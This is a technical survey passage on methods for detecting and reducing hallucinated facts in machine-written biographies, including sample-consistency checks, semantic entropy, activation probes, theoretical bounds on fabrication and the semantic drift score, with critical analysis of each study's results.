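The prompting and entailment versions of SelfCheckGPT clearly beat token probabilities. The other three versions did not beat the probability of GPT-3's least likely token at finding sentences with errors, though they were slightly better at ranking whole passages. LLaMA's probabilities did badly, probably because they also reflect how far GPT-3's style differs from LLaMA's.

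When a source exists, checking against it works better than comparing samples. Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and the prompting version's correlation rose from 78.3 to 85.9.

The prompting version also takes a lot of computation, because checking an average passage of eight sentences against 20 samples requires about 160 questions to the judge model. Using four samples cut the number of questions by four fifths and lowered the correlation only to 76.5.

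Newer judges have improved results only slightly on this test set. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) reports a correlation of 77.5 for a consistency check with GPT-4o. The same check reached only 21.1 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, so good results on biographies don't carry over to every kind of text.

### Semantic entropy

Samples can also differ in wording while agreeing on the facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

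The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. Semantic entropy (SE) is then

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The value is 0 if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. If the model's probabilities are not available, the discrete version uses the number of answers in a group divided by the total number of answers.

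A model asked four times where Aldersund was born might answer "Stavanger", "Oslo", "She came from Oslo" and "Bergen". By meaning, these answers form three groups with shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the semantic entropy is 1.04. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 1.39, the maximum for four answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models, drawing ten answers per question. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true, after showing it several alternatives, scored 0.70.

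Some errors came from how the program grouped answers. Some Llama 2 samples gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998", and others gave it as "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the program put them in separate groups and flagged the answer.

#### Adapting it to biographies

A biography contains many facts, and a model may simply mention them in a different order each time. If a program regenerates the second sentence of a biography, one sample may describe the person's family and another their profession. Comparing the two says nothing about whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proceed claim by claim:

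1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averages over the questions.

One test of semantic entropy used 150 hand-labeled claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The sample is too small to show slight differences between methods.

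### Errors that every sample repeats

Comparing samples measures consistency, so it misses any false claim that the model makes every time. Suppose a model has learned from a widely copied web page that wrongly says Aldersund came from Oslo. All five samples would give Oslo, and the score would be 0. The same could happen without a wrong source if a model assigned Oslo to every obscure Norwegian, much as the WikiBio model of 2016 defaulted to a common occupation for Frederick Parker-Rhodes.

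Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims for semantic entropy to confabulations, their term for errors that change with the random draw. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones, which the method does not catch. Semantic entropy also gives a weaker signal when several fabrications follow one another, a problem discussed with the length experiments below.

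*SAC3* (2023) proposes rephrasing the question and asking a second model. In its example, a model keeps answering that 3691, a prime number, is divisible by 7 and 19. Rephrasing the question and asking a second model both produce the right answer, which exposes the error. For biographies, a second model helps less if both models were trained on the same faulty page.

In *Monitoring Decoding*, Chang, Cao and Lin (2025) object to sampling full answers for this reason and because it makes users wait. Their method instead checks a partial answer while the model is still writing it.

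### A comparison on newer models

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), researchers from CVS Health compared many of these methods on the same texts. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, answered the 500 biography prompts from FActScore and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The researchers sampled ten extra answers for each prompt.

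The study tested three main ways to score a claim. The simplest uses a small classifier to estimate how strongly each sample entails the claim, then averages the results. The graph method pools the claims from all the samples and links each one to the samples that entail it, so that well-connected claims score higher. The question method generalizes the procedure that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies. The table gives each method's best AUROC on biographies, as a range across the five models. The last column applies the study's cost formulas to a biography with 25 claims.

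| Method | AUROC | Extra model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by samples | 0.72–0.79 | 11 |
| Graph of claims | 0.73–0.80 | About 31 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 176 |

The simplest method did about as well as the graph-based method and much better than the question-based one, which needed far more computation. Using more than five samples barely improved results, so the entailment method could work with about six extra outputs. On the science and geography prompts, the best methods scored only 0.67 to 0.72.

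Bouchard and colleagues use the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor to explain the poor result for questions. She is also a comedian, writer and singer, so if the program asks for her profession, the model can give a different correct answer each time, and the claim looks false. If the program asks whether she was an actor, the question reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger claims that each contained several facts, which probably made it easier to write questions with one right answer.

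The scores can also help to edit a text. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, deleting the less certain half of the claims raised accuracy on biographies from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 wrong ones, but also about 27 of the 72 correct ones. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited text looks more confident than the original, because readers can't see which claims the program deleted.

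Because the labels came from Wikipedia, a detector loses points for marking a true claim as correct if the article leaves it out. The scores are also better for ranking claims than for estimating probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean a claim has an 80% chance of being true.

### Linking facts across a long article

Checking claims one at a time ignores how they depend on each other. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LHD, a benchmark for errors that involve distant parts of a text. It contains 300 encyclopedia-style articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about people, places and other subjects. The articles average 644 tokens, about three times the length of the GPT-3 passages, and each comes with five further samples. Three annotators labeled the sentences using reference works, then searched the web for anything still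 unclear.

Their detector, HRKG-HD, turns every article into a graph. It stores each fact as a subject–relation–object triple with added qualifiers, such as a date or place. "Aldersund won a gold medal in 1923" becomes (Aldersund, won, gold medal) with the qualifier "year: 1923". Facts that mention the same person or thing are connected, and a neural network mixes information from neighboring facts into the representation of each one. The program then looks for a matching fact in the other samples, with the same subject, a similar relation and at least one qualifier of the same type. A matched fact gets the score

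consistency = similarity of the objects + average similarity of the shared qualifiers

If another sample dates the medal to 1931, the objects match, but the different years lower the score. When a fact has no match, a language model checks the claim by working backward from it. A low score marks the sentence as false.

Here is how often each method labeled sentences correctly, next to a trivial program that marks every sentence as false.

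| Method | GPT-3 passages about WikiBio people | LHD |
|---|---|---|
| Mark everything as false | 73.0% | 91% |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 61.7% | 58.0% |
| GCA, an earlier graph method | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| HRKG-HD | 86.0% | 74.3% |

HRKG-HD came first among the detectors on both sets, but on LHD a trivial program that flags every sentence would beat all of them, because the annotators labeled 91% of the sentences as false. The choice of thresholds may explain part of this. Li, Chen and colleagues considered only thresholds at or above a method's average score, so semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT could flag only sentences that looked worse than average, although nearly all the sentences were false. Within that range, they chose the threshold that gave the best results on the test data, which makes the scores higher than they would be on new articles.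 They also used SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore version, which had performed much worse than the prompting version in 2023.

The result on the GPT-3 passages is more convincing, because HRKG-HD beat the trivial program by 13 points. In LHD, HRKG-HD scored 79.4% on errors that depend on distant facts, compared with 69.4% for GCA. The two tied at 63.9% on errors that do not depend on other facts. This fits the idea that using links between facts helps detect errors, but the researchers measured distance on the same kind of graph that HRKG-HD uses, which may favor it.

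### Rejecting doubtful sentences during writing

*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARS, a method that checks each new segment as the model writes, rejects it if it seems invented and samples another. The model then continues from text that has passed the check. This is meant to stop one error from leading to another, which a detector that runs after the article is finished can't do.

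According to Papernotes (2026), in a summary under the same title, the model writes one sentence, and a detector splits it into claims and computes the semantic entropy of each. SHARS keeps the sentence if all its claims pass and discards it if none do. If only some pass, a language model writes a new sentence from the ones that did. The program stops after several rejected sentences in a row, so an article about an obscure person may be short or missing.

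The detector adapts semantic entropy to biographies in two ways. It pairs each claim with the person or thing it describes, which makes the questions less ambiguous, and it prompts the model to list every valid answer, which addresses the problem with Katherine Ryan's professions. On the biography set that Farquhar and colleagues created, the new detector reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the open model Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.66 for the original method.

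Papernotes also reports results for Qwen3-32B on the FActScore prompts. One setting of SHARS favors detail and the other favors precision. Self-Endorse, an earlier method, also compares samples.

| Method | Prompts answered | Supported facts per text | Unsupported facts per text | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
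| SHARS, more detail | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, more precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

SHARS cut the number of unsupported facts by more than half and increased the number of supported ones. Deleting claims from a finished text can't add supported facts, so the extra sampling did more than filter out claims. Some of the gain in precision may come from declining harder prompts, especially in the stricter setting, which left almost a fifth of prompts unanswered. The figures also don't show how much SHARS reduced error propagation, because removing doubtful claims raises precision even if earlier errors don't cause later ones.

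In a separate test without the rewriting of mixed sentences, the program had to throw away every sentence that contained a doubtful claim, so the share of prompts it answered fell from 91.8% to 54.4%.

SHARS needs roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as ordinary writing. That may be acceptable for one important article, but the total becomes very large for an encyclopedia of a million. Reading the model's internal activations takes less computation. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method performs about as well as comparing many samples and needs only one.

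## Entity probes: detecting invented names and dates inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers (activations) for each token it reads or writes. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict, for example, whether the date the model has just written is wrong. The probe doesn't need a reference work or repeated samples, but it can work only if the activations differ between dates the model learned in training and dates it invents.

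### Why a model guesses a birthday

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, link the guessing to facts that occur only once in the training text. Suppose a text states birthdays ten times. Seven of the statements are about Albert Einstein or Marie Curie, and the other three are about three people who appear nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 3/10. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing predicts that about 30% of further statements from the same source would be about people who are not in the first ten statements. A model trained on those ten can't know the new people's birthdays, and if it states dates for new people as often as the source does, it will almost always be wrong. The predicted errors therefore concern people missing from the training text, not the three singletons, which the model may remember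 perfectly.

The theorem covers only models fresh from pretraining. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate below a similar upper limit. This is what the two formulas give for birthdays if s is 20% and δ is 0:

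| Birthday statements in the training text | Error rate is at least | A calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No useful bound | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The rule that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors is thus an approximation for very large texts. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, also treat the correction terms as negligible for realistic amounts of data, so only the singleton rate and the calibration remain.

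Calibration here concerns only the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. It is measured by δ, the difference between how often the model produces these answers and how often they occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, if the two frequencies differed, scaling the probabilities of all these answers up or down together would lower the training penalty.

The proof turns the model into a true-or-false classifier. The classifier sorts an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For birthdays missing from the training text, the classifier can do little better than a 50% error rate, so the model gets nearly all of those birthdays wrong.

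The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that questions come up as often as they did in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the first two assumptions fail. The assumption that matters most for encyclopedias is that each answer is random and independent of the others. This assumption holds better for birthdays than for birthplaces, because a model can guess from the name Tove Aldersund that a botanist was probably born in Norway.

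Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier bound that left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), the result implies that a calibrated model's error rate is roughly equal to the probability of statements missing from the training text. But one version of the result gives no meaningful bound if the training text is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

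Models often invent references, even though book and article titles tend to recur on web pages and in reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest another explanation, that neural networks may store titles poorly.

The theorem also does not make fabrication inevitable in finished systems. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 preprint that a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates. Such a program is badly calibrated in the sense above, as would be any model that later training had taught not to guess.

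### Why guessing survives later training

Most benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives a little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

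Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, then guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the confidence threshold t is 75%. Guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365 − 3 × 364/365, or about −2.99, compared with +0.003 without a penalty.

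They tested how this affects the choice between two versions of a model. The cautious version answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, cautious | Score with stated penalty of 1, ordinary | Score with stated penalty of 1, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
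| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the cautious version of all four models. The ordinary versions were overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

In a biography, abstaining usually means leaving out a detail. FActScore doesn't penalize this, but F1@K does, because it rewards supported facts up to a target number. Below the target, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A biography with 12 supported claims out of 28 has an F1@20 of 0.5, so a guess raises the expected score if it has a better than 25% chance of being right. A random birthday falls below that threshold, but a guessed nationality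 could easily exceed it.

### Signals of familiarity

A model's activations may show when it is guessing. Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2025) and the Anthropic team that studied Claude 3.5 Haiku both found directions in the activations that track whether a person or thing is familiar to the model. A direction is a fixed set of weights, and the sum of the activations under those weights separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these directions also affect whether the model tries to answer or abstains. Claude refuses by default, and familiarity suppresses that refusal.

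Such signals seem to reflect how often a subject appears in a model's training text. Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024), in *HALLUCANA*, trained two sets of classifiers on a model's activations. One set learned from whether the model had answered trivia questions correctly, and the other only from how often groups of three entities, such as Barack Obama, US president and 2008, occur close together in the training text. Both predicted the accuracy of machine-written biographies about equally well, and their predictions were highly correlated. But Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which signals of truth changed with small variations in the data or differed between tasks.

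Since a model can recognize a name without knowing the person's birth date, a useful probe has to judge each date and place separately.

### Labeling names, dates and citations

To build such a probe, Obeso and colleagues first needed labels for individual tokens. FActScore and SAFE couldn't supply them because they rewrite a text as short claims, which no longer line up with the words the model produced. Obeso and colleagues instead labeled entities, such as people, organizations, places, dates and citations, exactly where they appeared in the text.

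The researchers started with 2,280 LongFact prompts and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, legal cases and answers with references. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered them. For each answer, Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities, searched the web and labeled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be correct in context, so a real person in the wrong role counted as an error. The researchers treated the last two labels alike, so their "hallucinated" entities include unverifiable ones. They discarded any labeled phrase that did not occur word for word in the answer, because Claude occasionally invented one.

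The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a larger test, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, and the labeling program caught 729 of them (80.6%). It correctly labeled every planted error it picked out but failed to pick out the other 175. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

### Training the probes

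The linear probe reads the activations h of one token, about 95% of the way through the network's layers, and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If w·h + b is 2, the probe gives the token an 88% chance of belonging to an invented entity, and if it is −2, a 12% chance.

An entity can span several tokens, and often only one of them is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the final "02". An entity's score is therefore the highest score among its tokens. Training begins by penalizing mistakes on every token, with ten times more weight on tokens inside entities. It gradually shifts to penalizing mistakes in the entity score, so the probe can focus on the digits or names that matter.

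The second type of probe also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the network. These change the activations to make invented entities easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. Without a constraint on the adapters, the altered Llama-3.1-8B won only 35.9% of comparisons with the original, as scored by a judge model, and its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities raised these figures to 52.8% and 71.2%. The penalty barely weakened detection, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe.

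### Comparison with semantic entropy

Obeso and colleagues applied semantic entropy to long answers by cutting the text off just before an entity, sampling ten short continuations and measuring how much their meanings differed. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first number is AUROC, and the percentage is the share of errors a method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

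| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

Semantic entropy probably does worse on long text because a model can continue a sentence in several true ways. The comparison did not include Farquhar and colleagues' question-based procedure for biographies, which partly avoids this problem.

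The probes had another advantage on long text because they were trained on labels from the same program that produced the test labels. They may have learned some of its tendencies, such as flagging obscure details that a web search can't confirm. The TriviaQA and MATH results don't have this problem because the right answers were known in advance. But TriviaQA was easier than usual because the researchers kept only questions that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe lost slightly to semantic entropy on MATH and lost to ordinary token entropy on TriviaQA. The LoRA probe came first on every test for both models.

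Asking the models whether a given sentence in their own answers contained a hallucination worked much less well. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. Training the models to answer this question barely helped.

### Transfer between models and tasks

The MATH result is surprising because the probes were trained only on factual text, and a mathematical solution contains few names or dates to invent. The probes may have picked up a broader signal that an answer is wrong.

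A probe trained on long answers also worked well on trivia, scoring within 0.05 AUROC of one trained on trivia. Probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding training examples did not close the gap. The short question sets that most earlier studies used are therefore a poor substitute for labeled articles.

A probe can also check text written by another model if the probe's own model reads that text. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on text the probe's own model wrote. Probes in larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to check. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect signs of factuality that different models share. The reading model may also compare the text with what it has learned, which would explain why small models are worse at checking text from larger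 ones.

### False alarms and missed inventions

The best probe caught 72% of invented entities in long answers at a false alarm rate of 10%. How useful that is depends on how many of the entities are invented. The table applies those rates to a biography with 40 entities.

| Invented entities | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 40 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 64% |
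| 1 of 40 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 16% |

When the writing model is more accurate, a larger share of the probe's flags are false alarms. Since recent models make far fewer errors than the ones in this study, a probe would need a much lower false alarm rate to be useful with them. Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the labeling program missed.

Many errors also contain no invented name or date. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution and a real year, but it may be false of the person described. The labeling program sometimes marked the whole phrase as an error, and the probes learned to catch some of these errors, though they were not designed to.

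Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop a model mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know" if any token scored above a threshold. On SimpleQA, a threshold of 0.5 raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it answered from 27.9% to 50.4%, but cut the share it answered from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from about 21 to 10. The researchers consider the method too unreliable for practical use. An encyclopedia could lose less by removing only the doubtful date from an article, but they did not test this.

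### HALLUCANA: looking a few words ahead

HALLUCANA is designed to prevent false details before the model generates them. A first classifier reads the activations at the end of the prompt and can block the whole biography. During writing, a second classifier runs only where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. After "Buckingham", for instance, "Palace" is nearly certain and needs no check.

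At an uncertain point, the program takes the three likeliest tokens and continues each for up to eight tokens, usually enough to complete a statement. The classifier scores each continuation, and the program discards any that fall below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

model's own score × (classifier's score)^α

where α sets how much the classifier counts. Suppose the model has written "Tove Aldersund was born in", the threshold is 0.2 and α is 1. These scores are invented.

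| Next word | Model's own score | Classifier's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.5 | 0.1 | Discarded |
| Bergen | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21, chosen |
| Stavanger | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

If all three fail, the program writes a period. This avoids the false statement but can leave a broken sentence.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the 500 FActScore biography prompts with two older open models, Falcon-7B and Flan-UL2. They report up to 2.5 times better quality than the comparison methods, with less than a sixth of the computation. The quality index combines factual precision, the number of facts and the share of prompts answered. It subtracts 0.2 from a biography's precision before multiplying by the number of facts, so a rise in precision from 30% to 45% would by itself multiply the index by 2.5. The improvement in accuracy may therefore be much smaller than 2.5 times.

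The classifiers were trained only on short questions, and Obeso and colleagues' probes performed worse on long text when trained that way. Training on labeled biographies might improve the classifiers, although the two studies used different models and kinds of classifier.

### Misremembered, mislearned and invented facts

A wrong date can have several origins, and the singleton argument covers only one of them. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, sorted errors by searching large collections of training text:

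- Type A: the correct fact is in the training text, but the model gets it wrong anyway.
- Type B: the training text contains the false statement, or a true one that the model takes out of context.
- Type C: the training text contains neither, and the model has made something up.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. The training text may include news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya.

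The mix of error types depended on the task. When Llama models gave US senators the wrong college, the correct one was often in the training text (Type A). Non-existent software packages were frequently Type B errors. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of them appeared in the training text, for example as private modules or under outdated names. The researchers also asked about meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. When models described such a meeting, the two names rarely occurred in the same training document, so Type B errors were uncommon.

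These results are rough. The makers of most of the models had not published their training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that the models had probably been trained on. The package figures rest on only 25 to 73 invented names per model. The study also scored biographies but did not trace their errors, and all the models are now old.

The singleton argument explains Type C best. It assumes error-free training text, which excludes Type B, and it doesn't explain why a model would get a senator's college wrong when the training text included that fact. The types probably also differ in how easily a probe can detect them, though none of these studies tested this. A model may represent a false statement that appeared many times in its training text much as it represents a true one, so a probe is likely to miss Type B errors, just as comparing repeated samples does.

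## The semantic drift score: locating where a text goes wrong or leaves its subject

A biography with 20 true claims and 20 false ones has a factual precision of 50%, whether the errors are scattered through the text or all come at the end. Errors at the end are much easier to fix, because an editor can remove them with a single cut. Spataru and colleagues introduced the semantic drift score in 2024 to measure how cleanly a text divides into a mostly correct part followed by a mostly incorrect one.

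They describe semantic drift as a departure from the subject set by the prompt, which can make a text less coherent, relevant or truthful, and illustrate each problem with made-up biographies of the rapper Iggy Azalea. A biography loses coherence if it gives her birth date as 7 June 1990 and then says she was born in 1989. It loses relevance if it goes on to mention that Mariah Carey and Eminem are singers, and truthfulness if it calls her mixtape *Ignorant Art* an album.

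### How the score works

FActScore's procedure first labels each atomic fact as supported or unsupported. A program then tries every place where it could cut the list of facts in two. For a cut after the first k of N facts,

score at k = ½ × [supported facts before the cut / k + unsupported facts after the cut / (N − k)]

The semantic drift score is the highest value over all the cuts, and the cut that produces it is the drift point. A score of 1 means that every supported fact comes before every unsupported one. An optional setting, m, rules out cuts that leave fewer than m facts on either side.

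In the example that Spataru and colleagues draw, a paragraph has 17 facts. Seven of the first eight are supported, and seven of the last nine are unsupported. One order that fits this description is the following, with 1 for a supported fact and 0 for an unsupported one:

1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0

| Cut after fact | Supported before | Unsupported after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 8/16 | 0.75 |
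| 4 | 4/4 | 8/13 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 7/8 | 7/9 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 8/12 | 4/5 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 9/15 | 2/2 | 0.80 |

The cut after the eighth fact has the highest score, so the paragraph scores 0.83. The margin is small, and changing one or two labels could shift the drift point by several facts.

### Results for 500 biographies

Spataru and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write Wikipedia-style passages about 500 people. A chat version of the same model split the passages into facts. On 180 older biographies, scores based on the chat model's splits correlated at 0.94 with scores based on human splits.

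The average drift score was 0.78, or 0.80 without the 41 passages that were entirely right or entirely wrong. Other models of the time had similar scores.

| Model | Factual precision | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 24.6% | 0.77 |
| Falcon-40B | 25.9% | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.8% | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.6% | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 0.78 |

Precision more than doubled from the top of the table to the bottom, while the drift score hardly changed. All of these models are long obsolete, and current ones are far more accurate.

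Errors usually started early. Fewer than 7% of Llama 2 70B's passages had ten correct facts before the first wrong one, and in 37% the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts. Passage length did not correlate with drift score. For very famous people, the scores formed a single bell curve. For obscure people, they tended to split into a high group and a low group. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the model either had learned a few facts about an obscure person and started inventing after stating them, or had only vague information and mixed true and false facts from the start.

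They also read passages with high scores and found at least three kinds of drift:

- **Repetition.** A passage about Queen Suthida of Thailand correctly called her a former flight attendant, then got stuck in a loop. It went on to make her a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World.
- **Making up information.** A passage about the rugby player Steve Cummins had one correct fact, followed by an invented international career and four invented clubs.
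- **Plausible information.** The passage about Matthew Perry was good for several sentences before it reached the fraternity, a detail that probably came from text about his father.

Only the last kind involves material about someone else, and even there Perry remains the subject. These examples contain little topic drift in the ordinary sense.

### How much of the score is chance

A text that mixes true and false facts without any clear order should score above 0.5 on average, although Spataru and colleagues expect about 0.5. Their figure would be right if the place of the cut were fixed in advance. If 45% of the facts are supported and the order is random, the average score at any given cut is (0.45 + 0.55)/2 = 0.5. But the program picks the highest-scoring cut out of dozens, and cuts near the ends can easily score high by chance, because a side with a single fact is always either 0% or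 100% supported.

A text with 44 facts, 20 of them supported, is close to the Llama 2 70B average. If its facts are shuffled and a supported one lands first, a cut right after it scores (1 + 24/43)/2 = 0.78, the same as the average that Spataru and colleagues reported. If an unsupported fact lands last, a cut just before it scores (20/43 + 1)/2 = 0.73. At least one of these happens in about 75% of random orders, so an average of 0.78 is weak evidence of drift by itself. This also makes it less surprising that so many models scored about the same.

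The early drift points have the same problem. Spataru and colleagues found that drift points clustered at both ends of the passages, with more at the beginning, but chance alone would produce clusters at both ends. Some of the 37% are probably passages that began with a true statement, such as the person's occupation, and then mixed true and false statements in no particular order.

Spataru and colleagues ran a permutation test on the passages that scored 0.75 or more, about 40% of the total. They shuffled each passage's labels 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled version scored at least as high as the original. They report the average proportion as less than 0.02 in the main text but less than 0.02% in the appendix. The second figure is a hundred times lower, so one of them is presumably a mistake.

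Even the weaker figure is good evidence that a large minority of the passages went from mostly right to mostly wrong. If the facts in every passage were in random order, the 40% of passages with the most striking order would still average around 0.2 on this test. A passage that scored 0.78 only because its first fact happened to be right would do badly, since almost half of its shuffles would match that score. The test doesn't cover the other 60% of passages or show that the average of 0.78 is high.

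As a second check, Spataru and colleagues required at least three facts on each side of the cut (m = 3), and 45% of the passages still scored above 0.75. A random ordering of the 44-fact text would score that high only about 15% of the time, because it would need something like three supported facts in a row at the start or five unsupported ones in a row at the end. This comparison is rough, since real passages vary in length and accuracy, but it supports the same conclusion as the permutation test. It would help to report the score with m set to 3 or more, next to the average for shuffled texts.

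The score also works poorly on accurate text. Suppose a biography has 35 facts and one is wrong, roughly the error rate OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking without web access. If the wrong fact comes last, the drift score is 1, the maximum. If it comes second to last, the score is 0.75, and if it comes in the middle, the score is 0.53. One error can't show a trend, so for current models a researcher would have to pool the errors from many texts and look at how the error rate changes with position.

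Studies that do look at position disagree. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites the drift result but found no systematic rise in false claims toward the end of the machine-written texts it examined. Those texts were mostly much shorter than the Llama 2 passages, and too few had more than 12 claims to support firm conclusions about long texts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for five facts in one answer and found that accuracy fell by about 5% with each position. The prompt set the order of the facts, so the models could not have put the ones they knew best first. The length experiments below examine the causes of such declines.

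### Stopping early

If a text is mostly right up to the drift point and mostly wrong after it, cutting it there should make it more accurate. Spataru and colleagues first measured how well a perfect cut would work, using the fact labels to find the drift point. A model doesn't have these labels while it writes, so the team then tried two rules that work without them.

The rule that needs less computation uses the special marker that a model produces to end a text. Normally the program stops only when it selects this marker as the next token. Under the rule, it stops as soon as the marker is among the five (or ten) most likely next tokens.

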